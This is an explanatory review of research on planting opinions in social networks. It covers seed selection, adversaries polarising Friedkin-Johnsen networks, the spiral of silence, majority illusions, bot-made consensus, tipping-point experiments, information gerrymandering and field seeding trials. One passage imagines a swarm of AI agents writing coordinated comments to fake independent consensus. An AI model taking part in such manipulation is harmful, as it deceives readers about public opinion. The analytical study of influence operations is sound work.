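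Greedy selection did better than picking the users with the most followers, and picking those who posted most did worst. For the threshold goal in the French network, though, greedy selection's advantage shrank as the number of targets grew, and picking users in order of harmonic influence centrality eventually did as well.

All these numbers come from a model that assumes the 100 targets already follow the planted account. Gaining those followers would be a large part of the work for a real operator with no reputation. The model also counts a user who moves from 0.49 to 0.51 as a success. The number of stubborn users, whose opinions largely determine the outcome, is uncertain too. The paper gives a Brexit total of 23,705, but its counts for the two ends of the scale add up to 7,702 in one place and 20,843 in another.

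Hunter and Zaman also did not include a benchmark that picks targets at random, so their study cannot show how many more random targets a campaign would need to get the same effect.

### A few more seeds, picked at random

For messages that pass from person to person, a campaign can often make up for picking its seeds at random by adding very few more. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) use the independent cascade model, in which each newly informed person gets one chance to tell each contact and succeeds with probability c. They find that either random seeding with a few extra seeds reaches more people than the best possible seeds, or even the best seeds reach few people.

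Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), a draft of the same article, gives the example of a large star-shaped network of n people, where everyone else knows only the hub and c is 1/2. Seeding the hub informs about n/2 people on average. A random seed is almost certainly one of the hub's contacts, who tells the hub half the time, so it informs about n/4. With x random seeds, the hub hears unless all x fail to tell him, so the average is about (n/2)(1 − (1/2)^x). Five random seeds therefore inform about 97% as many people as seeding the hub.

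The same logic applies without a hub. If ties form at random and people would pass the message to more than one contact on average, the ties that would carry the message connect a large share of the population in a single cluster. Everyone in that cluster hears the message once one member does. If the average is 1.5 contacts, the cluster contains about 58% of the population, so one random seed lands in it 58% of the time, and five random seeds all miss it only about once in 80 attempts. If the average is one contact or fewer, there are only small clusters, and the share of people informed shrinks towards zero as the population grows, even if the planner knows in advance who will talk to whom.

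Akbarpour and colleagues compare random seeding with the choices of an all-knowing planner, who does at least as well as any real campaign could. In simulations with 1,000 people and an average of 1.5 contacts each, seven random seeds reached about 95% as many people as the planner's five. On part of Facebook's network, with nearly 4,000 users and a 5% chance of passing the message along each tie, ten random seeds reached more people than 11 chosen for their centrality. Central people tend to reach the same audience, so later picks add fewer new people.

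Mapping a social network offline is also expensive. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate that mapping the social ties in 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. A few more leaflets or visits would cost far less. This argument against mapping is weaker on platforms where anyone can look up who follows whom.

Information spreads more slowly from random seeds than from central ones. In the Indian villages, random seeding needed fewer than nine extra seeds to match central seeding over three or more rounds of conversation. It needed more, though still fewer than 15, when only the first one or two rounds counted. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the theorems describe averages over random networks and cover only large cascades, so a particular network may behave differently.

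Precise targeting also relies on a map of the network that will contain errors. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and McCormick show that a small mistake about who the first seed was can greatly change a forecast of where the message will spread. This matters less to a campaign that wants a large audience anywhere than to one that needs to reach a particular district.

### When hearing it once is not enough

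The independent cascade model describes how people hear about something, which takes only one informed friend. People may want more than one friend's word before they adopt a new habit or back an unpopular position. Researchers call this complex contagion. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) explains that they usually model it with a threshold, the number or share of a person's contacts who must adopt before that person does.

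Random seeds do badly when people need more than one exposure before they adopt, because the seeds rarely land near one another. Suppose 1,000 people live in 100 clusters of ten, everyone knows everyone in their own cluster, and each person adopts once two contacts have. Ten seeds placed in pairs in five clusters bring the total to 50 adopters. Ten seeds scattered at random have about a two-in-three chance of converting nobody else. Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but expect their result to hold if enough people need only one exposure. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, found signs that farmers in Malawi needed more than one exposure, and central seeds did matter there.

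However, a threshold does not always favour seeding the best-connected people. In the star, outer people know only the hub, so if they need to hear from two contacts, seeding the hub converts nobody. In *The Influence “Paradox”*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) argue that this holds more widely, and that targeting well-connected people works less well when ties are concentrated around a few of them.

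A campaign therefore needs to know how people respond before it can tell whether a map of the network is worth having. The map adds little for spreading news, but it can determine whether a behaviour that needs reinforcement spreads at all. In that case, the useful information may be who knows whom, which a ranking by number of contacts leaves out.

### Campaigns that want discord

Some campaigns aim to sow discord rather than help one side win. A US indictment accused the Russian Internet Research Agency of having this as a strategic goal, and researchers have since asked which seeds would sow the most discord. They mostly use the Friedkin-Johnsen model and two measures. Disagreement is the sum of squared gaps between connected people's expressed opinions, with each gap multiplied by the tie's weight, Σ w_ij (z_i − z_j)². Polarization is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average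 opinion, Σ (z_i − z̄)², whether or not they are connected.

A seed that works well for shifting opinion may not work well for polarizing it. In the Friedkin-Johnsen office, persuading the hub raises the average opinion exactly as much as persuading an outer colleague. But polarization is more than eight times as high with the outer colleague (0.19, against 0.02 with the hub), because the hub's many contacts dilute his new view.

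Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, study an adversary who can take over k accounts and set their innate opinions anywhere from 0 to 1. They prove that the adversary should always choose 0 or 1, and that polarization can rise by at most 3k.

Diminishing returns do not hold here, as an example with two connected people shows. Both start with an innate opinion of 1/2, so there is no disagreement. Changing one person's innate opinion to 0 leads them to express opinions of 1/6 and 1/3, a disagreement of 1/36. Changing the other's to 1 as well moves the expressed opinions to 1/3 and 2/3, a disagreement of 1/9. The second change adds three times as much disagreement as the first, so the 63% guarantee does not apply.

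Chen and Rácz ran a greedy algorithm on a network of 548 Twitter users who had discussed an election in Delhi. Taking over the 20 accounts it picked raised disagreement from 0.48 to 2.12 and polarization from 0.29 to 2.34. An adversary who instead picked the people with the most average opinions did nearly as well in many of the tests. Someone in the middle can move half the scale in either direction, while someone near an extreme may have little room to move further toward it.

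Polarization rose eightfold, but opinions were close to unanimous at the start. Averaged over the 548 people, the figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.02 before the attack and 0.07 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that increase comes from the 20 hijacked accounts themselves.

The greedy algorithm also needs to know everyone's private opinion. In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) asked how much an adversary could do knowing only who is connected to whom. Their adversary can change k people's opinions, but only to 1. They also proved that maximising disagreement is NP-hard, as Chen and Rácz had conjectured.

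Knowing people's opinions added little. Across 11 networks, methods that used only the map raised disagreement almost as much as methods that used every opinion, and the largest gap was a factor of 1.4. When nearly everyone holds roughly the same view, that view hardly affects the choice of seeds. The gap widened as opinions became more varied, and the methods did much worse when the average opinion was already close to the extreme that the adversary was pushing.

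Tu and colleagues also tried the seeds a conventional campaign would choose. On their five larger networks, radicalising the most connected 1% of users changed disagreement by −2.7% to +1.5%. Seeds from a standard influence-maximisation algorithm did only slightly better (−2.4% to +1.6%), and random seeds did better than both on all 11 networks. So a list of a platform's most influential users is a poor guide to where this kind of attack would do the most damage.

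For several networks in these tests, the researchers drew people's opinions at random, and for some of the Twitter data they inferred them from the political accounts that people followed. Tu and colleagues concede that it may be too strong to assume an adversary can radicalise chosen people as much as it likes. Changing someone's innate opinion is the hard part of persuasion, and in these models the adversary does it without difficulty.

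### Which networks split most easily

Gaitonde and colleagues start from full consensus and cap the sum of the squared changes the adversary can make to innate opinions. They ask how the shape of the network limits the damage.

Any set of opinions is a weighted sum of basic patterns (the eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian matrix). Each pattern has a number λ, which is large if friends disagree in that pattern and small if they mostly agree. Averaging multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + λ), so one unit of budget spent on a pattern leaves a disagreement of λ/(1 + λ)², which peaks at 1/4 when λ is 1. Disagreement is lower on either side of this peak because patterns that divide close friends fade as the friends talk, and patterns that divide distant groups survive but leave few ties across which anyone disagrees.

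If the adversary wants disagreement and polarization together, the network's weak point is clearer. The most the adversary can achieve per unit of budget is 1/(1 + λ2), where λ2 is the smallest λ apart from that of full agreement. This limit is higher when λ2 is small, which happens when the network divides into two large groups with few ties between them (a sparse cut).

In a network of two groups of three friends, a single tie joins one member of each group. If an adversary moves one group's innate opinions from 0 to 1, its members end up expressing 0.875, 0.875 and 0.75, and the other group's members 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If all six people know each other instead, with weaker ties so that the total weight is the same, the same attack leaves the two groups at about 0.63 and 0.37. Polarization is 0.69 in the divided network and 0.10 in the mixed one. Disagreement across ties is nearly equal,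 at 0.31 and 0.29, because the divided network has only one tie between the groups.

Among networks with the same total tie weight, the one in which every pair of people is tied equally strongly resists this attack best. Sparser networks can also resist well if every large group has many ties to the rest.

People may form their opinions in one network and disagree with each other in another. Two neighbours who follow the same accounts online will grow closer in their opinions, but if each follows a separate community, nothing online brings their opinions together, and they still meet in person. Gaitonde and colleagues find that such a mismatch usually helps the adversary, and always does when the two networks divide people along very different lines, although they construct exceptions in which it hurts. They suggest that this helps explain why outsiders have managed to sow discord through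 social media. But their theorems show only how such a campaign could succeed, and the best-studied case, the Russian operation of 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions.

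## How can a minority change what people say in public?

In the averaging models, people partly adopt the opinions they hear. A campaign can also change what people say without changing their private views. Suppose most residents of a street privately object to closing it to cars, but each believes that the neighbours want it closed. Some will say they want it too, and others will stay silent. A visitor who went door to door would conclude that the street supported the closure, although no resident had heard an argument for it.

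### Copying and keeping quiet

People often treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, interviewed in PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus*, gives the example of a bus queue where everyone is waiting around the corner, so it makes sense to wait there too. He and his colleagues altered the comments under a blog post about climate change to create an apparent majority, and found that this could influence readers' own attitudes.

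People can stop voicing an opinion without changing their minds. In *The Spiral of Silence*, Noelle-Neumann (1974) argued that most people fear isolation more than error, so they watch which views are gaining and losing ground and speak less when their own seems to be losing. In her account, this silence then leads others to stay silent too.

She tested this with surveys in West Germany, mostly in 1971 and 1972. Respondents imagined passengers on a long train journey discussing a controversial subject, and said whether they would join in. Among people who expected socialism to take hold in the country, 53% of the 229 who welcomed the prospect said they would talk about it, against 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. If everyone had done as they said, about 121 people would have spoken up for socialism and 109 against it, even though the worried group was much larger.

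On two other subjects, minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long losing struggle leaves a "hard core" who would rather be isolated than conform.

What people say they would do on an imagined train journey is weak evidence of what they actually do, and confident people may both talk more and assume that others agree with them. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of only 0.10 between feeling supported and speaking up, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation was no weaker online. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people discussed issues that affected their own lives with family, friends or neighbours, whose disapproval is harder to avoid than a stranger's.

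In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) collected 439 survey responses from members of 12 political communities on Reddit, a discussion site. A language model proposed contentious topics, and members confirmed that these were acceptable to discuss. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time. Most people say nothing online anyway, so it matters more that they were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote posts that shared their view, which takes one click.

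Feeling outnumbered is only one reason people stay silent. In *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment* (2025), researchers asked 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in private Reddit communities. Those who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing. A few abusive accounts might therefore silence their opponents without appearing to be a majority.

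### A majority that is not there

Even with no fake accounts at all, people can misjudge what most others think, because well-connected people appear on more contact lists.

Suppose a club has 15 members, and only its three organisers want to raise the membership fee. The organisers all know one another. The other 12 members form six pairs of friends, and each of the 12 knows her friend and two of the organisers, with each organiser knowing eight of them. Two of each ordinary member's three contacts therefore want the rise, so all 12 see majority support among their contacts, although only 20% of the club wants it.

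The organisers make up a fifth of the club, but they fill 30 of the 66 places on members' contact lists, or 45%. In general, if a share p(k) of people have k contacts and the average number of contacts is ⟨k⟩, then people with k contacts fill a share k·p(k)/⟨k⟩ of the places. If the three supporters were instead ordinary members from different pairs, they would make up at most a third of anyone's contacts.

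*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) named this effect and measured how large it can get. The study generated networks of 10,000 people, a few of them very well-connected hubs, gave 5% of the people a trait, and then shifted the trait towards those with more connections. In the most unequal networks, 60% to 80% of people then had the trait among most of their contacts. In a real network of political blogs, where hubs tend to link to small blogs, a trait held by 20% of blogs could look like a majority to as many as 60% to 70% of them. If people adopt whatever most of their contacts do, such a minority can convert nearly everybody, as it would in the club.

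The researchers assigned the traits themselves, so these figures describe what a network makes possible, not what its members believed. Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* that when opinions are scattered at random, the chance that most people are under the illusion approaches zero as the network grows. The same happens when opinions depend on how many contacts people have but ties form purely at random. But in more realistic networks, which have strong hubs and ties that partly depend on location, the chance can approach certainty.

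A campaign that pays well-connected people to voice an opinion deliberately makes that opinion more common among people with many connections. Recruiting people at random may work nearly as well for spreading news, but it is a poor way to make a minority opinion look like the majority view.

### Synthetic consensus

An operator can also invent the contacts, creating a synthetic consensus that misleads readers mainly about whether the opinions are independent. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true, and any one commenter would be right about it 60% of the time. If ten people who made up their minds separately all endorse the claim, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58 to 1. If one operator, or a swarm of AI agents under one instruction, wrote all ten comments, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at best. A reader who mistakes these comments for ten separate opinions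 will be too confident in the claim, even if the rest of their reasoning is correct.

According to Sokolova's *Bots On Russian Social Media*, propagandists use bots and trolls to distort users' idea of what most of the nation thinks. Even a few such accounts can take over a discussion and produce something like the spiral of silence, because they are active, aggressive and all on the same side.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, built a simulation based on the spiral of silence. Without bots, the network drifted to a consensus, and the most central agent's view won 60% to 70% of the time. In a highly polarised network, a bot share as low as 2% to 4% could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two cases out of three, depending on the bots' positions and the network's density.

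If the two camps start out evenly matched, each would win half the time without bots, so the bots raise their side's chance of winning only from one half to two thirds. A spiral also magnifies small early advantages by design. The result does not carry over to a debate in which one side starts well ahead, and the consensus is only in what people say, since the losing side has merely stopped talking. *Social bots and mass media manipulated public opinion through dual opinion climate* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adds the mass media to this kind of model as a second place where people look for signs of what others think.

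### An experiment with planted participants

Critical mass is the share of a group that must hold to a new position before the rest switch to it. Estimates from theory and from studies of women in organisations ranged from 10% to 40%. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment to vary the size of a minority and observe the effect, using 194 people recruited online.

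Researchers divided the participants into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both members typed a name for it. Each earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. Then the confederates, whom the researchers had planted in the groups, all began using a different name and never gave it up.

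The ten groups formed five pairs, and one group in each pair had a smaller minority than the other. Minorities of up to 21% failed every time. They won some converts, but all of these eventually went back to the old name, and in the final round an average of only 6% of ordinary participants used the new one. Minorities of 25% to 31% succeeded every time, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

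The sharp change follows from a simple rule: people use the name they have met most often in their last 12 or so encounters. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. In a group of 24 with four confederates, an ordinary member meets a confederate in about 17% of her encounters, and the chance that at least seven of her last 12 partners were confederates is about 0.17%. With six confederates, that chance is about 1.8%. Adding two confederates therefore makes her roughly ten times as likely to use the new name, and when she does, others become more likely to meet it too.

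Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their simulations, the threshold was near 24% for people who remember 12 encounters but about 40% for people who remember 100. If people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough. Each person made up 3–5% of a group in the experiment, so ten groups could not have located the threshold precisely.

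Time matters too. As long as the confederates never give in, a minority of any size wins eventually in this model, because the only state that cannot change is the one in which everybody has adopted its name. Below the threshold, this could take practically for ever. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, let the committed minority move around a network and found that in many set-ups it always won, given enough time, so they turned to measuring how long it took. They also cite controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues (2021), who could predict where a group would tip from measurable features of its members. If the tipping point depends on who is in the group, there is no single percentage for a campaign to aim at. (Committed minorities can tip populations of AI agents as well.)

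### A name and a belief

The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. They earned money by matching and lost it by failing to match. People who disagree with their neighbours about immigration may face social disapproval, but they also have their principles, interests and party to consider. The software chose the participants' partners, so they could not avoid the confederates, whereas people on a social network can unfollow a tiresome account. Nobody campaigned for the old name.

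In the simulations, a committed minority could overturn the old convention even when people preferred it by two to one. But the simulations treat that preference as a fixed bonus for matching on one name, which is not much like a conviction that the other side is wrong.

The experiment is a better guide to conventions of speech, such as which word for a group of people counts as polite or whether members of a forum swear. These conventions matter in politics because they affect which opinions people feel able to voice. Centola and colleagues point to the commenters the Chinese government pays to steer online discussion towards national pride and away from grievances, though they did not test whether this works.

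### Gerrymandering what voters see

Another experiment, reported in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019), did give people sides. Its 2,520 participants played a voting game in groups of 24, split into two parties of 12. Players earned $2 if their own party won at least 60% of the vote, 50 cents if the other party did, and nothing in a deadlock. For four minutes, they could change their voting intentions while watching a poll of a few other players. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reports that players almost always planned to vote for their own party unless the poll projected a win for the other side, in which case about half switched.

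The researchers then changed who appeared in whose poll. Suppose every poll covers six players, and every player appears in six polls. Each yellow player sees four yellows and two purples. Six of the purple players also see four yellows and two purples, and the other six see only purples. Eighteen of the 24 players therefore see polls that show yellow winning, although the parties are the same size and all players are equally visible. If half of the six misled purples switch to yellow, yellow wins with 15 of the 24 votes. The purple party has wasted much of its influence on people who already agreed with it, as a party does when hostile mapmakers pack its voters into a few districts.

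To measure this, Stewart and colleagues score each player by the share of their poll that comes from their own party. If that share is below one half, the score is minus the other party's share. In the example, each yellow player scores 2/3, while six purple players score −2/3 and six score 1, so yellow averages 2/3 and purple averages 1/6. The difference, 1/2, is the influence gap, and the experiment used a gap of that size.

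| Set-up | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | none favoured (48% for yellow) | 55% |
| Polls arranged to favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | none favoured (51% for yellow) | 15% |
| Both parties have bots | none favoured (50% for yellow) | 0% |

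The bots always backed their own party, which raised its vote share. But most of those games ended in deadlock, so the favoured party did not win significantly more often than its rival. Planting participants who never change their vote in a group that has to agree on something may prevent agreement.

Stewart and colleagues also found influence gaps in online political discussion and, using co-sponsorship of bills as a sign of influence, in the US Congress and several European legislatures. Some were as large as gaps that moved the vote by more than ten percentage points in their model. That does not mean that any real vote moved so far, because players in the game wanted to avoid deadlock and had only a partial poll to go on, whereas voters in most national elections can read published surveys. A voter who would rather have deadlock than lose ignores the polls, so changing which ones she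 sees has no effect on her.

### When the planted voices leave

Centola and colleagues kept their confederates playing until the end of every game, so nobody knows whether the new names would have lasted after they left. If people follow the 12-encounter rule, whether a new name lasts depends on when the confederates leave. In a group with six confederates and 18 ordinary members, seven of whom have switched, someone still using the old name has 23 possible partners. Thirteen of them use the new name, so she will probably switch. If the confederates leave at that point, only seven of her 17 remaining partners use it, and the group will probably drift back to the old name. Once all 18 have switched, the new name should last after the confederates leave, because nobody has any reason to return to the old one.

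How the seeds leave can also matter. In the club, suppose all 12 ordinary members have come out for the higher fee because most of their contacts had. If the organisers then say they have changed their minds, each ordinary member has two contacts against the higher fee and one in favour, so all 12 switch back. If the organisers instead resign and disappear, each ordinary member's only remaining contact is a friend who supports the higher fee, so all 12 keep supporting it. A paid celebrity whose contract ends is more like the first case if she then says what she really thinks. The second case occurs when a platform quietly deletes a network of fake accounts.

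Silence may take longer to end. People silenced by a planted crowd still hold their old opinions, but they cannot hear one another, and the first to speak takes the same risk as before. Noelle-Neumann's hard core are the most likely to speak first. She also thought that people's willingness to speak depends more on where they expect opinion to go than on where it stands. If so, removing the planted accounts would help little where people believe the real public has already adopted the accounts' view.

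## What happened when real communities were seeded?

Researchers have seeded villages, schools and apartment buildings with vitamins, vaccination reminders and anti-bullying campaigns, then measured what the rest of the community did. The better trials randomly assign whole communities to different ways of choosing seeds. If researchers seeded only half of a village, neighbours would soon pass the message to the comparison half. Randomising whole villages avoids this, but it makes precise results harder to get, because a trial with thousands of participants may have only nine villages for each method.

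### Asking people for a friend

A campaign that wants well-connected seeds would normally have to map the network first, but the friendship paradox offers a shortcut. In 1991 the sociologist Scott Feld showed that, on average, people have fewer friends than their friends do. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, trace this to the same cause as the majority illusion, which is that people with many friends appear on many people's lists of friends.

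In the club described earlier, three organisers have ten contacts each and 12 ordinary members have three each, an average of 4.4. A member drawn at random is an organiser 20% of the time. Without a map of the network, the campaign can ask that member to name one of her contacts at random. The person named is an organiser 57% of the time and has 7.0 contacts on average.

Feld also gave a formula. If ⟨k⟩ is the average number of friends and σ² is the variance, a person found by following a randomly chosen tie has on average

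⟨k⟩ + σ²/⟨k⟩

friends. The club's variance is 7.84, so the formula gives 4.4 + 7.84/4.4, or about 6.2. This is lower than 7.0 because a tie picked at random often starts from an organiser, and most of an organiser's contacts are ordinary members. The extra term disappears only if everybody has the same number of friends, so the shortcut works best where a few people hold many of the ties.

In 176 Honduran villages, according to Lee and Jo, people had 6.89 friends on average, and those friends had 8.40. The gap can be far wider online. In one set of Twitter data, random users had 42 followers on average, while the accounts they followed had about 1,600.

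### Chosen seeds against random ones

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested the shortcut in 32 villages in rural Honduras, with 5,773 participants. The seeds, 5% of each village, received either multivitamins or chlorine for purifying water, with instructions and four tickets to give to people outside their household. Anyone given a ticket could exchange it at a local shop for the same product and four more tickets to pass on. Every redeemed ticket therefore counts as spillover. For each product, the seeds were random villagers in nine villages, friends named by random villagers in another nine, and the people named as a contact by the most others in a third nine.

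The named friends were the best seeds for vitamins, and the most connected villagers did worse than random seeds. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people tend to know one another, so their influence may stay in one part of the village. The choice of seeds made no difference for chlorine.

These comparisons pool all the tickets from nine villages, but tickets from the same village are not independent, since one helpful shopkeeper could raise redemptions across the village. The researchers therefore also fitted a model that accounted for differences between people and villages. In the first wave, people redeemed tickets from named friends at 1.65 times the rate of tickets from random seeds (95% range 1.10 to 2.47). The second wave, which went beyond the seeds' own contacts, showed no clear difference.

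A campaign can also ask people directly who spreads news well. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2018) tested this in 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*. They told three or five households in each village about a promotion in which anyone who rang a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. The prizes did not depend on how many people rang, so nobody had a reason to keep the news quiet. The researchers chose the households at random in a third of the villages and chose those of respected elders in another third. In the rest, they chose the households of "gossips", people whom villagers had named as the ones to tell about a fair or a new loan.

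In Haryana, another Indian state, the same team recruited six people in each of 521 villages to spend a year reminding others about vaccination camps. Seeds whom villagers named as good at spreading information brought in more children than randomly chosen household heads did. Seeds named as trustworthy brought in a number between the two, which was not statistically distinguishable from either.

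| Trial | Measure | Random seeds | Seeds chosen in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras, vitamins (Kim and colleagues) | Tickets redeemed | 66.2% | 74.3% (named friends), 61.0% (most connected) |
| Honduras, chlorine (Kim and colleagues) | Tickets redeemed | 55.6% | 54.5% (named friends), 55.9% (most connected) |
| Karnataka, prizes (Banerjee and colleagues) | Calls per village | 8.1 | 11.7 (gossips), 6.9 (elders) |
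| Haryana, vaccination (Banerjee and colleagues) | Children per monthly camp | 18.1 | 23 (gossips) |
| Mumbai, iron-fortified salt (Lee and Jo) | Women who bought it | 13% | 21–22% (named friends, or pairs of friends) |

The Haryana averages imply a gain of 27%, though the paper's abstract gives 22%. Alexander and colleagues ran the Mumbai trial in 50 residential buildings. In buildings without seeds, 7% of women bought the salt. Random seeding therefore nearly doubled purchases, and seeding friends tripled them.

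Banerjee and colleagues also asked how villagers could pick good seeds, since earlier research had found that people know little about who is friends with whom outside their own circle. They proved that a villager can do this without knowing these friendships. If she counts how often she hears news about each person, her ranking will eventually match how well news from each person spreads. The gossips also did better than their place in the network could explain, perhaps because villagers know who is talkative and whom others listen to.

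These findings seem to conflict with the theoretical result that a few extra random seeds can match the best ones. Banerjee and colleagues reply that the result holds only when there are many seeds, information has a long time to spread, and people need to hear it only once, and that none of these conditions is plausible in their villages. In Karnataka, using five seeds instead of three made no significant difference to the number of calls.

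### Two years in 176 villages

Another trial in Honduras varied both the number of seeds and how they were chosen. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, enrolled 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in the west of the country. They assigned each village to have 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100% of its households seeded, with the households picked either at random or by asking random households to name a friend. Each combination got 11 villages. The two methods are the same at 0% and 100%, so 22 villages had no households seeded and 22 had all of them seeded.

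Health workers visited the chosen households monthly for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, birth, newborn care and treating diarrhoea. Two years after the first survey, a separate team questioned both visited and unvisited villagers again on 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices.

The visits had a significant direct effect on 33 of the 117 measures among the households that received them, and a significant spillover to unvisited households on 18. With 117 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant by chance alone. Eighteen is well above that, but some may still be flukes. In a pooled analysis in the same paper, 49 measures showed spillover, and only 13 of those also showed a direct effect. It is hard to see how neighbours could pick up a habit that the visits had not taught the visited households, so the test for direct effects may have been too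 strict, or some of the spillovers may be noise.

Airoldi and Christakis judged each method by how many households it had to seed before a village became statistically indistinguishable from one where every household got visits. Asking for friends needed fewer households on 34 of the 117 measures, with an average saving of 7.4 percentage points. Many households missed visits. When they counted only households that had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, asking for friends needed fewer households on 93 measures, but the average saving fell to 2.9 points. For people in households outside the programme, whose response is the real test of seeding, the average saving was about 1.5 points.

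"Statistically indistinguishable" is also an easy standard to meet when the data are noisy, as Airoldi and Christakis say theirs were. When every household was seeded, 95.1% of people agreed that a father should accompany the mother to prenatal care. The figure was 94.4% when 39% of households were picked at random and 94.2% when 32% were picked as friends. For this question, the seven-point gap in the share of households needed therefore depends on differences of less than one percentage point in people's answers.

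The trial gives better evidence that influence can travel beyond a seed's own contacts. The earlier Honduran trial was too small to detect this. Of the 44 practices measured, 11 spread to households directly tied to a visited household, and 10 spread further. The effects weakened with distance.

### Facts, habits and norms

Airoldi and Christakis conclude that knowledge spreads more readily than behaviour, but their comparison of the two seeding methods supports this only weakly. Asking for friends was the more efficient method for 20 of the 68 knowledge measures and 13 of the 44 practices, about 30% of each, and the average saving was 7.7 points for knowledge and 7.0 for practices. The difference was clearer when a larger share of the village received visits, which helped practices more than knowledge, as one would expect if people want to see several neighbours do something before they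 try it.

Some lessons were also easier to teach than others. Where no household received visits, 29.5% of people knew that babies should have only breast milk for six months, compared with 50.7% where every household did. For the use of zinc against diarrhoea, the figures were 68.7% and 75.5%. Friend-based seeding tended to help more with easily taught lessons, but the correlation was only 0.20, so ease accounts for about 4% of the variation in that benefit.

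The contrast between vitamins and chlorine fits this pattern. Villagers already thought well of vitamins, which are simple to take. They knew chlorine as a laundry product, and purifying water with it takes several steps. The farmers in Malawi who seemed to need more than one exposure were also being asked to change how they worked.

A school trial came closer to steering opinion, because it tried to change what pupils regarded as normal. In *Changing Climates of Conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2020) surveyed 24,191 students at 56 middle schools in New Jersey, asking each to name up to ten schoolmates they chose to spend time with. In 28 randomly selected schools, they invited an average of 26 students per school to campaign against conflict for a year. They also chose these seeds at random, so the number of "social referents" among them (students in the top 10% for nominations) varied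 by chance from school to school.

The seeds acted under their own names, signing posters, posting on Instagram and giving orange wristbands to students they saw helping someone. The researchers first estimated a 30% fall in disciplinary reports of conflict, the figure in the title of Princeton University's *Students With Influence Over Peers Reduce School Bullying by 30 Percent* (2016). In a 2018 *Correction* they lowered it to 25%, because they had divided an adjusted estimate by an unadjusted one, and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. The fall was larger where more of the seeds were social referents (well-known students). According to a 2016 article of the same title, these students also spread the perception that conflict was less normal. So the evidence that well-known students changed the norm is stronger than the evidence that the programme reduced conflict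 overall.

*Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) notes that field comparisons of seeding strategies have needed large, specially designed experiments and still given imprecise estimates. It proposes a way to learn more from existing trials. When researchers choose seeds by lottery, some of the groups drawn resemble those another strategy might have picked. If a group was twice as likely to be chosen under friend nomination as under the lottery, its result counts double in the estimate of what friend nomination would have done. The paper applies this method to the school trial.

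### Friends and turnout on Facebook

The best-known experiment on influence between friends online concerned voting. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) studied American adults who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

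Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect on turnout. Faces also raised the share who clicked "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%. That increase was much larger than the increase in turnout, so the faces probably led many people to announce a vote they would have cast anyway.

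To measure spillover, Bond and colleagues compared friends of people who had seen the message with friends of people who had not. They treated the fifth of friendships with the most interaction as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends out of 149. Each close friend who saw the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. When they reshuffled the treatment at random, 95% of the results lay between −0.181 and 0.174, so the effect is slightly outside the range expected by chance. Ordinary friends affected only whether people clicked the button.

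Across the whole network, these small effects add up to about 60,000 extra votes from the message itself and 280,000 through close friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population. Both totals are uncertain. The 0.39-point estimate has a standard error of 0.17, so the direct effect could be roughly 9,000 to 111,000 votes.

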